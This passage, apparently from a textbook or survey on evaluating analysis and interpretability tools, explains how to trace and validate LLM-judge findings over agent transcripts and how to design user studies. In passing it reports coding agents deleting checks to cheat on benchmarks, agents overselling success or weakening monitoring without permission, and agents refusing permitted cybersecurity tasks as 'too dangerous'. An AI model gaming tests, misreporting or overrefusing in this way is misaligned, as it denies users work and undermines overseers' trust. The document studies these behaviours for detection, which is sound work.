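To trace the 12%, her colleague first reads the query in step 3, which takes its data from step 2. He then opens one of the 120 matches in step 2's results table and reads the explanation. If the agent asked for citations when it wrote the plan, the explanation links to the passage where the coding agent deleted a check. He can read what came before that passage and decide whether he agrees.

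The groups in step 4 take longer to trace. Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that a step can cite only the items it received directly. Step 4 received explanations, so a statement such as "most of these agents deleted a check" links to explanations, and her colleague has to go through step 2 to reach the transcripts. If step 2 misread a transcript, step 4 will repeat the mistake.

The settings are also worth checking. According to Docent's documentation, Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the judge receives a run's messages but not its metadata unless the plan includes it. If permission to edit tests was recorded only in the metadata, the judge would wrongly flag an agent that edited them with permission. Docent can hold reading steps until the analyst approves them, which lets her correct the prompt before it runs 1,000 times, but the agent's analysis script can override her approval setting.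 Docent also saves money by reusing saved answers when someone reruns an unchanged step, so getting 120 matches again would not show that the judge is consistent.

Transluce demonstrated the system on SWE-rebench, a benchmark in which agents resolve recent problems from software projects. The plan was to take the first 200 successful runs, ordered by ID number, and have a judge score each for cheating. The team found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes. Docent assigns these IDs at random, so the 200 runs are effectively a random sample. A reader can confirm this from the query.

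Tracing a number to its source does not show that the explanation based on it is correct. In another case, described on 3Blue1Brown's page *3b1b Talent*, Transluce reports that GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The newer model timed out in 49% of its runs and the older one in 29%, and Transluce concluded that time-outs caused the gap. A reader can trace the 49% to particular runs, but the model may have timed out because it was struggling with the tasks. Rerunning those tasks with more time would test the explanation better, as adding the packages did for InterCode. Transluce's documentation advises people to use a language model's comparison of two models to propose hypotheses, not to validate them.

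### From a question to a validated scanner

A judge's verdicts also need checking against human labels. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for this, with examples in Inspect Scout. The UK AI Security Institute built this open-source tool with the company Meridian Labs, and the US standards agency NIST contributed practices from its own transcript reviews. Inspect Scout runs scanners, which are automated methods for detecting a pattern in transcripts, such as a keyword search or a judge.

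The seven steps are to define the purpose, prepare a database of transcripts, explore it, refine the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. Dubois and colleagues illustrate them with Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges that agents attempted ten times each. They began with the broad question of whether they could trust the evaluation. Scores were unexpectedly low, so they read some of the failures and found that agents had declined steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway through.

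They first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", which missed refusals in other wording. They then narrowed the question to whether refusals were affecting the results, and wrote a judge with four categories:

| Category | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| No refusal | Earnestly tried to solve the task |
| Partial refusal | Showed some refusal but made meaningful progress |
| Indirect refusal | Avoided the task without saying so |
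| Critical refusal | Refused persistently and never attempted the task |

The judge had to read whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In small trial runs, the judge sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of grading the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues changed the prompt. They also recommend requiring judges to cite the relevant passage, since judges sometimes report content that is not in the transcript.

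To validate the judge, a researcher labelled a set of transcripts by hand. The judge gave the same category as the researcher on 99.0% of 400 samples. Its F1 score for telling refusals from non-refusals was 0.998 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with sensitivity (the share of real cases that the judge flags).

These scores are excellent, but the paper leaves doubts about how they were validated. It names GPT-5 as the model it validated and then attributes the scores to Sonnet 4, so readers cannot tell which judge passed. This matters because Dubois and colleagues say that a new model needs fresh validation. While reviewing the results, they also widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable, then ran the revised judge on the same validation set. Because that set had become part of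 the design process, a fair test of the revision would need new labels.

They advise that the people who label transcripts should not know the judge's verdicts or what the researcher hopes to find. For subjective qualities such as harmfulness, they recommend several raters, because people disagree about them. They do not specify how many labels a validation set needs.

### What a judge's errors do to the result

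Even a fairly good judge can produce a misleading count. Suppose the judge in the cheating example has a sensitivity of 0.80, so it flags 80% of the runs that cheated. Its specificity is 0.95, so it correctly leaves 95% of the honest runs unflagged and wrongly flags the other 5%. If p is the true share of runs that cheated, the share it flags is

flagged = 0.80 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected prevalence:

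p = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge flagged 120 of 1,000 runs, so p = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. In whole runs, this is roughly:

| | Cheated | Did not cheat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 45 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 19 | 861 | 880 |

Only about 75 of the 120 flags are correct, or 62%. There are many false flags because honest runs are far more common. If the analyst reads all 120 flagged transcripts, she can remove the 45 mistakes but will still miss 19 cases. People reviewed every instance of successful cheating that NIST reported, but NIST still warns that its tool may have missed some. The analyst would have to read about 47 unflagged transcripts at random for each missed case she found.

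The correction depends heavily on the specificity, which the analyst has to estimate from labels. If she labelled 100 honest runs and the judge classified 95 of them correctly, the true specificity could plausibly be from 0.89 to 0.98. The corrected prevalence would then range from about 1% to 13%. An interface that displays "9.3%" should display that range beside it.

How she chooses transcripts to label also matters. Dubois and colleagues sensibly recommend sampling from every category of verdict, so that rare ones are represented. Suppose she labels 60 flagged and 60 unflagged runs. She would expect about 37 real cases among the flagged runs and only 1 among the unflagged. If she pooled the two groups, sensitivity would appear to be 37/38, or 97%. But the 60 unflagged runs represent 880, so the one missed case represents about 15. Weighting the groups by their real sizes gives a sensitivity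 of about 83%, which is much closer to the truth. This estimate is still rough because the sample contains so few missed cases.

The F1 score also changes with the proportion of runs that involve cheating. The judge in this example would score 0.86 on a validation set in which half the runs involve cheating, but 0.70 on the 1,000 runs. A validation record should therefore give sensitivity and specificity separately and state how the analyst chose the transcripts.

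False flags matter most when a behaviour is rare. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used judges to search 8,600 real transcripts for agents that oversold their success or weakened monitoring without permission. The rates of severe cases ranged from 0.0% to 1.9%. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 would have flagged about 5% of transcripts even if no agent had misbehaved, so the specificity of these judges must have been much higher. But if a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless transcripts, a measured rate of 1.9% would mean a true rate of about 1.1%, and about half the flags would be wrong.

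### Agents that explain features and circuits

Agents can also run experiments on a model's internals. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which searches for features related to a topic and then explains them. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model and records the activations. It then scores the hypothesis on seven measures and proposes revisions based on the weakest. It keeps several competing hypotheses, and if two different ones score about equally well, it reports that the feature may respond to more than one thing.

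In one case, the starting label for a feature described expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. All the refined hypotheses mentioned informal French, which the starting label did not. The saved history contains each hypothesis with its test prompts, scores and revisions, so an analyst can see which evidence led to French being added to the explanation.

The overall results are less convincing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared a label written in one attempt with the hypotheses from up to four rounds of revision. A revised hypothesis ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if there were four revised hypotheses and all five candidates were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance, which is close to the Gemini and Claude results and well above GPT-4o mini's. The agent also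 revised its hypotheses to improve the same measures that decided the ranking. These percentages therefore do not show how often the explanations are correct or that revision helps on average.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues could measure accuracy more directly in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so they knew what each of the 163 circuit components did. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, forms a hypothesis about its role and writes a test, such as patching its activation. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE records the failed hypothesis in its notes and tries again, up to three times.

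| Model running HyVE | Correct role category | Quality of description, 0 to 1 | Correct account of the whole task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common of the five role categories would have been right 44% of the time. The agents clearly did better than that at choosing categories, but their descriptions were much weaker. Two judges scored the descriptions and accounts of the task, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. They compared the judges with human raters on ten tasks and found substantial agreement.

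HyVE's saved steps show where the agents failed. The three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. GPT-5.4 then designed the best tests, but nearly half its code failed to run. If HyVE ran out of attempts, it kept its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation. An interface should mark such an explanation as untested, because it may read as fluently as one that passed.

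Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE did, in about 77% of cases. But it intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 tasks. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. An analyst who saw only the final answers could not have known which of these approaches it had taken. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible to human reviewers.

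Good results on small models did not always carry over to a larger one. On a circuit of ten components that helps Llama-3-8B add three numbers, human raters judged 8 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions fully correct and 6 of GPT-5.4's. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest description score on the benchmark, got 1 right and 7 wrong. It often described a component as causing the answer when it had found only that the component's activity was related to the answer. This is only one circuit, but the result suggests that a team should test an agent on the kind of model the agent will study.

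### Following a long analysis as it runs

An analyst who sees only the finished record may discover too late that the agent spent three hours on the wrong question. In *AdaLens*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that lets analysts watch and redirect an agent while it analyses data. They designed it over about six months with three researchers who used such agents for ordinary data analysis, not for interpreting models. One complained about having to save scripts and intermediate results that would otherwise disappear. Another said that existing tools favoured the final report and made the steps behind it cumbersome to trace.

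RaivenTracks records the charts that one person requests, but an agent may pursue several inquiries at once. AdaLens draws these inquiries as a storyline, a kind of chart that can show a film's characters as lines that meet when they share a scene. In AdaLens, each line represents a column of the dataset. The lines run through cards for the agent's plans, symbols for its individual findings and cards that summarise each inquiry. Selecting a finding opens its code, charts and output.

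If an agent were studying the animal classifier's errors, the lines for "weather" and "error" would meet where the agent compared fog with clear days. They might separate and meet again an hour later, when the agent returned to the question with a different definition of fog. The analyst could click the second finding to see why the agent had changed the definition. Another panel shows how much the agent has used each column, so she might notice that it has never used image size.

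The analyst can then tell the agent to focus on a finding, ignore it or elaborate on it, and can pause, change or stop a line of inquiry. This could prevent a lot of wasted work. It also lets her steer the agent towards the answer she expects, so the record should include her instructions along with the agent's findings.

Liu and colleagues evaluated AdaLens with two case studies and a user study. Participants gave it a high average score of 87.08 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ease-of-use questionnaire, and rated its support for monitoring and steering positively. The usability score measures how people felt about using AdaLens and doesn't establish that they would notice if one of the agent's findings was false.

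### Whether anyone opens the links

A language model judge lets an analyst cover many more transcripts in the same time. Reading 1,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take her about 167 hours. Reading only the 120 that the judge flagged and a random 100 of the rest would take about 37. She could then estimate the judge's false flags reasonably well, but its misses only roughly.

But the trail may make a wrong conclusion more convincing, as familiar charts did for some of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study. A plan with named steps and a citation for every claim looks at least as trustworthy as those charts, but a citation shows only that a passage exists, and the passage may not support the claim.

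The benefit therefore depends on whether people open the links. People who tried InsightLens often checked the attached evidence, but many of Kornowicz's participants left some of their links unopened. Neither group was interpreting a model or facing 120 flagged transcripts, which would take 20 hours to read. Many analysts in that position would probably open only a few.

Checking a few flags can be enough to reveal a problem if the tool chooses them at random. In the cheating example, 38% of the flags are wrong. If the analyst opens three random flags, there is about a 24% chance that all three are correct and she suspects nothing. If she opens ten, the chance is under 1%. Examples that the agent picked for its report can't be relied on in this way, because the agent may have picked the clearest ones. The tool could draw ten flags at random and ask for her own verdict on each before it shows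 the judge's explanation. It should also save which transcripts she opened, so that her colleague knows how much of the agent's work a person has checked.

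## Evaluating the tools with user studies

A developer can check in an afternoon that a saved state restores the right screen. It takes a user study to find out whether the saved state helps anyone reach or check a conclusion, because that depends on the people as well as the software. For example, a study can test whether analysts open the links in a record and whether they judge claims better when they do. Any one study can answer only some of these questions.

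### The claim each study can support

Suppose a team adds a history panel to the cow analyst's tool. The panel lists every test she has run, and a colleague can click any test to reopen it. The team could study the panel in five ways.

| Study | What the team does | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Design probe | Gives people a rough working version to learn about their needs | Analysts look for an old test by its photographs, not its date |
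| Think-aloud or pair session | Listens while someone works, alone or beside a researcher | People mistake the panel for a list of saved insights |
| Expert case study | Follows a few experts through a problem they care about | An expert can find a real fault with this tool |
| Controlled comparison | Has people do similar tasks with and without the panel | On average, the panel leads to more correct conclusions in such tasks |
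| Long-term field study | Watches a team use the panel in its own work for months | People still open the panel in the third month, mostly when someone questions a claim |

Gamut was a design probe, so its sessions showed how data scientists move between explanations. Participants used no other display for comparison, so the study could not establish that Gamut works better than an alternative.

Thinking aloud reveals reasons that a log doesn't record, but it may also make people more careful than usual. In a pair session, such as those for explAIner, the researcher may help a participant past a problem that would have stopped her if she were working alone. An expert case study benefits from a real problem and a person who understands it, but it can only show that something can happen, not how often it does.

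A controlled comparison can show that the panel caused a difference. The team either assigns people to the two versions at random, or has everyone use both, with half of them starting on each version so that practice doesn't favour one. But this usually requires an artificial task that fits into an hour or two.

Short sessions are a particular problem for provenance tools, because a history is most useful after people have forgotten what they did. Saraiya, North and colleagues (2006), in *An Insight-Based Longitudinal Study of Visual Analytics*, objected that short-term studies with preselected data and set tasks miss how people use a tool over a long period. They followed the analysis of a biological dataset from the raw data to the insights. But field studies like this seldom have a comparison group. If a team finds more faults after installing a history panel, the panel may have helped,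 or the latest classifier may have more faults.

### What to measure

The correctness of analysts' conclusions matters most and is the hardest to measure, because researchers rarely know the truth about a model either. Researchers can plant a fault in the training data, as Kaur and colleagues did with the ages in their census data, or use a model whose workings are already known, such as a small network trained to follow a given program. The model may not learn a planted fault, so researchers should confirm with an intervention that it did.

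Some participants should also get a model without the fault. Suppose 18 of 20 people report a background problem in a classifier that has one, but 12 of 20 report the same problem in a classifier that doesn't. The 12 false reports suggest that the tool makes people suspect backgrounds whether or not there is a problem, which evaluators couldn't tell from the first result alone.

Completion time is easy to measure but ambiguous. An analyst who finishes in ten minutes instead of twenty may have worked efficiently or skipped the test that would have refuted her conclusion. Comparing times makes sense only alongside correctness.

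Confidence also needs a comparison with accuracy:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of conclusions that are correct

If participants are 85% sure on average and 60% of their conclusions are correct, they are overconfident by 25 percentage points. A history panel that raised their confidence to 95% without changing their accuracy would increase their overconfidence to 35 points, but they would probably still rate it highly in a questionnaire. The *Narrative Scaffolding* study could not measure overconfidence because its tasks had no correct answers.

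One measure that directly concerns provenance is whether the analyst can retrace her own conclusion. A week after she writes it down, the researchers show it to her and ask which photographs she used, which model version she tested and what she ruled out. They can then score her answers against the log.

The second measure is whether a colleague can repeat the analyst's work. It needs two scores, one for whether he gets the same result when he reruns her test and one for whether he correctly judges her claim to be true or false. He could repeat the beach test perfectly and still accept a false claim because he reused her biased sample of cows.

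*Model Literacy* (2026) points out that evaluations may blame the charts or the interface for wrong answers when participants have actually misunderstood the analysis model inside the tool. It proposes testing separately whether people can read the visualization, whether they understand the model, and whether they can do the combined task. For example, a participant who mistakes the output of a tool's grouping algorithm for the classifier's output needs an explanation of the algorithm rather than a clearer colour scale.

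### Grading what people discover

A test with a planted fault measures whether people find that fault, but real analysts also find things nobody anticipated. Saraiya, North and Duca (2005), in *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*, therefore proposed evaluating tools by the insights people reach. Participants explore without preset tasks, and the researchers record each observation as an insight and grade it. Class notes by Song (2023) summarise the scale for domain value, or how much an insight matters in its field. Trivial observations get 1 or 2 points, recognising a particular process gets 3, and an insight that prompts, supports or contradicts a hypothesis gets 4 or 5.

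This method suits exploration much better than set questions do, but it requires experts to grade the insights, and their grades may differ. In *Characterizing the Quality of Insight by Interactions*, He, Micallef and colleagues (2020) took four scales from the method and asked whether logged actions could indicate how good an insight is.

Fourteen researchers from an institute for cancer therapy used a tool called MediSyn to explore how drugs affect tumours with particular genetic mutations, rather than to interpret a model. Each participant typed in a question, explored the data freely and wrote notes. The 86 notes included 25 requests for more data and two suggestions about the interface. The remaining 59 counted as insights, and two experts from the research team graded each one from 1 to 5.

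| Scale | Low grade | High grade |
|---|---|---|
| Directness to unexpectedness | Answers the question the participant typed in | Goes beyond that question |
| Correctness | The display or the internet shows it is wrong | The display or the internet shows it is right |
| Breadth to depth | Covers groups of drugs or mutations, or several tumours | Covers specific pairs of drugs and mutations |
| Domain value | A simple observation, such as one drug's effect | A pattern across the data, or a new hypothesis |

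The experts agreed only moderately when grading the insights. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, their agreement was 0.42 for both unexpectedness and depth, 0.29 for correctness, and 0.25 for domain value, which is what a team would most like to know. They discussed grades that differed by more than one point, then averaged the two.

He and colleagues then looked for common sequences of actions. In drill-down, a participant picked an item from a list and opened the details of its relations. In sampling, a participant moved to a new item from something already on the screen, then opened its details. People who did more sampling tended to have insights that were more unexpected (a correlation of 0.49, p = 0.024) and deeper (0.46, p = 0.033). People who did more drilling down tended to have insights of higher domain value (0.37, p = 0.081).

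The researchers tested many such pairs, so they calculated a corrected significance threshold of 0.003, and none of these correlations comes close to meeting it. They conclude that a tool could possibly predict an insight's value from the actions behind it. The study had only 14 participants and no result survived the correction, so these correlations would need testing in a larger study before a tool could use them to rank colleagues' notes.

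The scales also overlap. Broad insights tended to get higher grades for domain value, but the grading criteria favored them by giving low grades to observations about one drug and high grades to patterns across the data. Unexpectedness was also hard to measure, because some participants who noticed something new typed in a question about it, and the discovery then counted as a direct answer. Similarly, an analyst who was told to look for background effects and noticed a watermark would lose credit for an unexpected insight if she first wrote "check watermarks".

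Speed by itself is a poor measure of success because it can favor participants whose insights are less valuable. The three participants whose insights had the highest domain value spent an average of 8 minutes 36 seconds on each insight, while the three with the lowest spent 4 minutes 37 seconds. The slower group also used more of their own knowledge of the subject.

MediSyn also attached a trail of actions to each public note to show how its author had reached it. Only three participants opened these trails, but five said they helped explain the logic behind the notes, so some of the five were probably judging the idea or what they had seen during their training. This mismatch is a good reason to log whether people use a provenance feature as well as ask whether they like it.

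### What published evaluations report

Developers of visual tools for machine learning usually hope that an analyst's insight will lead to a better model. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined how often published papers show this happening. They read 52 papers, spending two to three hours on each. Every paper presented an interactive visualization, explained how people could use it to change a model or its data, and included an evaluation. The researchers noted whether anyone had acted on an insight, for example by relabelling training images or removing a layer from a network.

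| What the paper described | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| An action that someone actually took | 27 |
| – at least one of them by an expert | 15 |
| – only by the paper's authors, in their own examples | 12 |
| Only an action that someone could take | 15 |
| No action | 10 |
| **Total** | **52** |

Only 19 of the 52 papers described or measured the effect of an action, mostly as a change in accuracy or error. The other 33 gave no concrete evidence that the tool had improved any part of the machine learning process. All 52 included a case study of someone analysing data with the tool. About two thirds also collected users' opinions, but only eight measured how well users performed.

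A tool has not necessarily failed if its user takes no action. An auditor who correctly concludes that a model is sound, for example, has nothing to change. About half the papers emphasised interpreting and assessing models, and for these the right test may be whether the insights were true. But most papers did not test that either. They usually accepted an expert's judgement as sufficient evidence, and only a couple checked whether an insight held beyond the particular data or model it came from.

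Subramonyam and Hullman also criticise the choice of experts. Several papers relied on a few experts to help design the tool and then asked the same people to evaluate it. In three papers, the authors themselves served as the experts. People who asked for a feature are likely to understand it and be pleased to see it, so their reactions aren't much evidence of how other users would respond. The papers also said little about what the experts knew or why the researchers had chosen them.

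Familiar datasets cause a related problem. Nine papers used ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), seven used CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and six used MNIST (handwritten digits). Researchers have studied all three for years, so if a new tool shows that a network confuses sweaters with knitwear, or one digit with another, its developers may have known where to look. They may then build a tool that displays known patterns well but is much less useful on unexplored data. One team admitted that MNIST was too simple to reveal much about diagnosing and improving a model.

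A paper typically presented one to three successful examples without explaining how the authors found them. The tool is probably useful if the first example they tried was a success, but it may not be if they tried thirty, and readers can't tell which happened. The fog example raises the same doubt because the slices weren't counted.

Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that developers report seven things:

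1. every dataset they used in examples and evaluations
2. limits on the size of data or model the tool can handle
3. how long people need to learn the tool
4. what confused users and where they failed
5. the model's performance before and after any change that the tool inspired
6. the settings of any preprocessing, and how the developers chose them
7. how much time and effort it took to find the example insights

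Most of this reporting would take little work, because the developers already have the information. The fourth and seventh suggestions would probably help readers most, since they reveal the unsuccessful attempts. The fifth would take more work, and the developers of a tool that only explains models would have to find out what analysts did afterwards. The researchers call their suggestions tentative because they have not tested whether such reporting improves later work.

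A newer survey suggests that more papers now report actions, but it cannot show whether the evidence has improved. In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 200 papers from the main visualization conference between 2016 and 2025 and coded 184 after screening.

| What the paper reported | Share of 184 papers |
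|---|---|
| An action taken with the tool | 60.3% |
| An action taken outside the tool, such as in separate code | 12.5% |
| An action that the authors only envisioned | 12.0% |
| No action | 15.2% |

The first two rows add up to about 73% of papers with an action, compared with 52% (27 of 52) in the earlier survey. Xing and colleagues estimate that the share with an action in the tool has risen over the decade, to around 65% in the most recent years. However, the two surveys used different methods to select papers, and the new one does not separate actions by experts from actions by authors. It also has no category for whether the action had a measured effect, so it has no figure to compare with the earlier survey's 19 of 52.

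The 2026 paper claims "unequivocal evidence" for the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. Its counts show that researchers have built many tools that let people change a model. However, the survey did not collect results from comparisons, which it would need to show that the changes were improvements or that the tools made them easier to make. Provenance support was uncommon, with only about 15 of the 184 papers describing tools that let users save, restore or manage their experimental runs. Xing and colleagues recommend that future tools record how each human decision changed the model, so that users can compare runs and learn from their own experiments.

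### A comparison of two tools

*VIME* (Das Antar, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) helps analysts examine models that make a series of predictions over time. The researchers compared it with an existing tool in a study where people interpreted two real models. One model classified whether a driver was aggressive from the car's movements through an intersection. The other predicted how well people with multiple sclerosis would function physically at the end of a day.

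VIME draws these sequences as a Sankey diagram, in which bands connect each value to the ones that follow it and wider bands represent more cases. An analyst might keep only cars that go straight through an intersection with traffic lights, then follow the bands for those that stop halfway. A second tab shows the same selection in the data.

The researchers compared VIME with Google's What-If Tool, which combines several charts and explanation methods. They adapted the What-If Tool for sequences by loading the predictions for each point in time and adding scores for how much each feature mattered at that point. This made the comparison fairer, since the original tool was not built for the task, but the researchers wanted VIME to succeed and also decided how much to improve its competitor.

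The 14 participants, whom the paper calls experts, were graduate students with machine learning experience. Eight examined the medical model and six examined the driving model. In the first task, each participant recreated a given scenario with both tools, and the researchers varied which tool came first. In the second task, participants invented their own scenarios and could choose either tool. The researchers did not tell participants the tools' names.

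Twelve of the 14 participants chose VIME for the second task. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so people like these probably do prefer VIME. One of the other two later asked to switch to VIME because the baseline could not usefully display all 24 intersection layouts.

Participants also used VIME to find faults in models. One noticed that the driving model predicted that some cars would stop from over 50 miles an hour within the length of an intersection, which is physically impossible. He switched to the data tab, found no such case, and concluded that the model had generalised badly where data was missing.

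The paper's stronger claim, that VIME led to more accurate explanations than the baseline, has less support. The study was set up as a controlled comparison of two tools in a balanced order, but its main measures came from participants thinking aloud. Two researchers sorted what participants said and did into categories based on VIME's own design goals. They did not count errors, so readers do not know how many faults people found or missed with each tool. They also could not compare speed meaningfully, because everyone had a fixed time for each task.

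The two tools also differed in many ways. VIME had different charts, filters that carried over from one view to another, and a direct comparison with the data. Participants complained that they had to rebuild a scenario whenever they moved between the baseline's charts, and one wanted the system to restore it. Keeping the scenario in place may have helped them as much as the Sankey diagram did, but the study cannot separate their effects.

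### Isolating a provenance feature

To find out what a history panel contributes, researchers could compare two versions of the same tool. Both would have the same charts, explanation methods and notes box, and both would keep a log for the researchers, but only one would show participants the history and link their notes to it.

Suppose the researchers train two animal classifiers. For each, they plant three shortcuts in the training images, such as a date stamp on most of the horse photographs, and check that adding or removing each one changes the predicted label. They also choose three decoys, such as a wooden fence, and check that these do not affect the prediction. The study then has two stages.

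1. An analyst has 45 minutes to investigate the classifier. She decides for each of the six cues whether the classifier relies on it, and writes a report with her evidence and her confidence.
2. A second analyst, who has never seen this classifier, has 30 minutes to verify the report. He can use the tool, but he can't talk to her. He gives his own verdict on each cue and says how sure he is.

Each pair does this twice, once with the history and once without, using a different classifier each time. The researchers vary the order of the two versions and which classifier goes with each. They should name the main measure in advance, and the best choice here is how many of the six cues the second analyst judges correctly. They can also compare his confidence with his accuracy, and record whether his reruns matched the first analyst's results, which links he opened, and how often he accepted one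 of her mistakes.

A detailed record could help the second analysts find an error, or it could persuade them that a wrong claim is right. If the first analysts make few mistakes, the second analysts will have little to catch. The researchers could add prepared reports with known errors, such as a test run on the wrong version of the classifier.

If the second analysts do better with the history, it may have helped them understand the reports, or the first analysts may have worked more carefully because a colleague would see every step. The researchers could separate these explanations by removing the history from some reports before passing them on. This would require more participants, but it would help a team decide what to build.

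A list of six cues makes the task easier than real work, where nobody tells the analyst what to look for. Participants who use the history first may keep better notes in the second session, which would make the two versions look more alike. The researchers can check for this by comparing only the first sessions.

### How many people

The number of participants depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. They usually express it as

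d = average difference / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much results vary. When the same people use both versions, it measures how much the difference between each person's two scores varies. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 correct verdicts and the history adds 0.6 on average, then d = 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

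Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. For a test that looks for a difference in either direction, the number of people measured twice is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With d = 0.5 the formula gives 31.4, and a small correction for estimating the standard deviation raises this to 34. If different people use each version, the formula's result doubles and the correction brings it to 64 per group.

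In the model study, each pair counts as one unit because the second analyst's score depends on the first analyst's report. The study therefore needs 34 pairs, or 68 people, if every pair uses both versions. It would need 128 pairs, or 256 people, if each pair used only one version. Detecting a smaller effect of d = 0.3 would take about 90 pairs with every pair using both versions.

Few studies of model interpretation are this large. A study in which 14 people each use both tools, as in VIME's first task, has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size is about 0.8 or more. Such a study could easily miss a useful improvement, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the tools are equally good.

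Unanimous approval from a small group is also weaker than it sounds. All nine people who tried explAIner liked its provenance features. If a share p of all potential users would object to a feature, the chance that none of nine randomly chosen people objects is (1 − p)⁹. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28

Even if none of nine participants objects, up to about 28% of users might still object (a one-sided 95% upper bound). This assumes that the nine are typical users who say what they think.

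### What small studies are good for

The same arithmetic supports small studies when the aim is to find design problems. If a problem affects 30% of users, the chance that at least one of nine participants runs into it is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96%. With five participants, the chance is still 83%. For a problem that affects 10% of users, the chance with nine participants is 61%. One person who gets stuck is often enough, because the researchers can see what went wrong and fix it without knowing how common it is.

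In the VIME sessions, participants could not directly select a single sequence in the Sankey diagram and had to keep adding filters until only one was left. Selecting one sequence was much easier in the baseline. Das Antar and colleagues also report that users may struggle to recall insights from earlier scenarios and apply them to new ones, and they suggest interactive cards that bring those scenarios back. A study that recorded only correct answers might have missed both problems. In an early trial of PatchLens, two of the ten participants exposed the trouble with spaces at the end of a prompt.

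Small studies also uncover uses that nobody planned. The action trails in MediSyn were meant to help readers understand the reasoning behind a note. One participant, unsure what kind of discovery to write about, opened the trails of two public notes and wrote a hypothesis modeled on the second trail. A trainer might welcome this use, but someone who wanted independent opinions would not, and neither would have thought to ask about it in a questionnaire.

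Subramonyam and Hullman defend exploratory work on similar grounds. Many of the papers they criticise resemble design studies, in which researchers build a tool for a particular group's problem and reflect on what they learned. It may be too early to expect such work to be repeatable across other teams and models. They object to papers that use a few successful sessions to claim that a tool improves machine learning in general.

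A team building a new history panel should first test it with a few people at a time and fix the problems they encounter. If the first five analysts cannot find the button that reopens a test, a comparison with 34 pairs would measure the effect of a badly placed button. Once the problems are fixed, the team should stop changing the panel and run the comparison with participants who had no part in the design.
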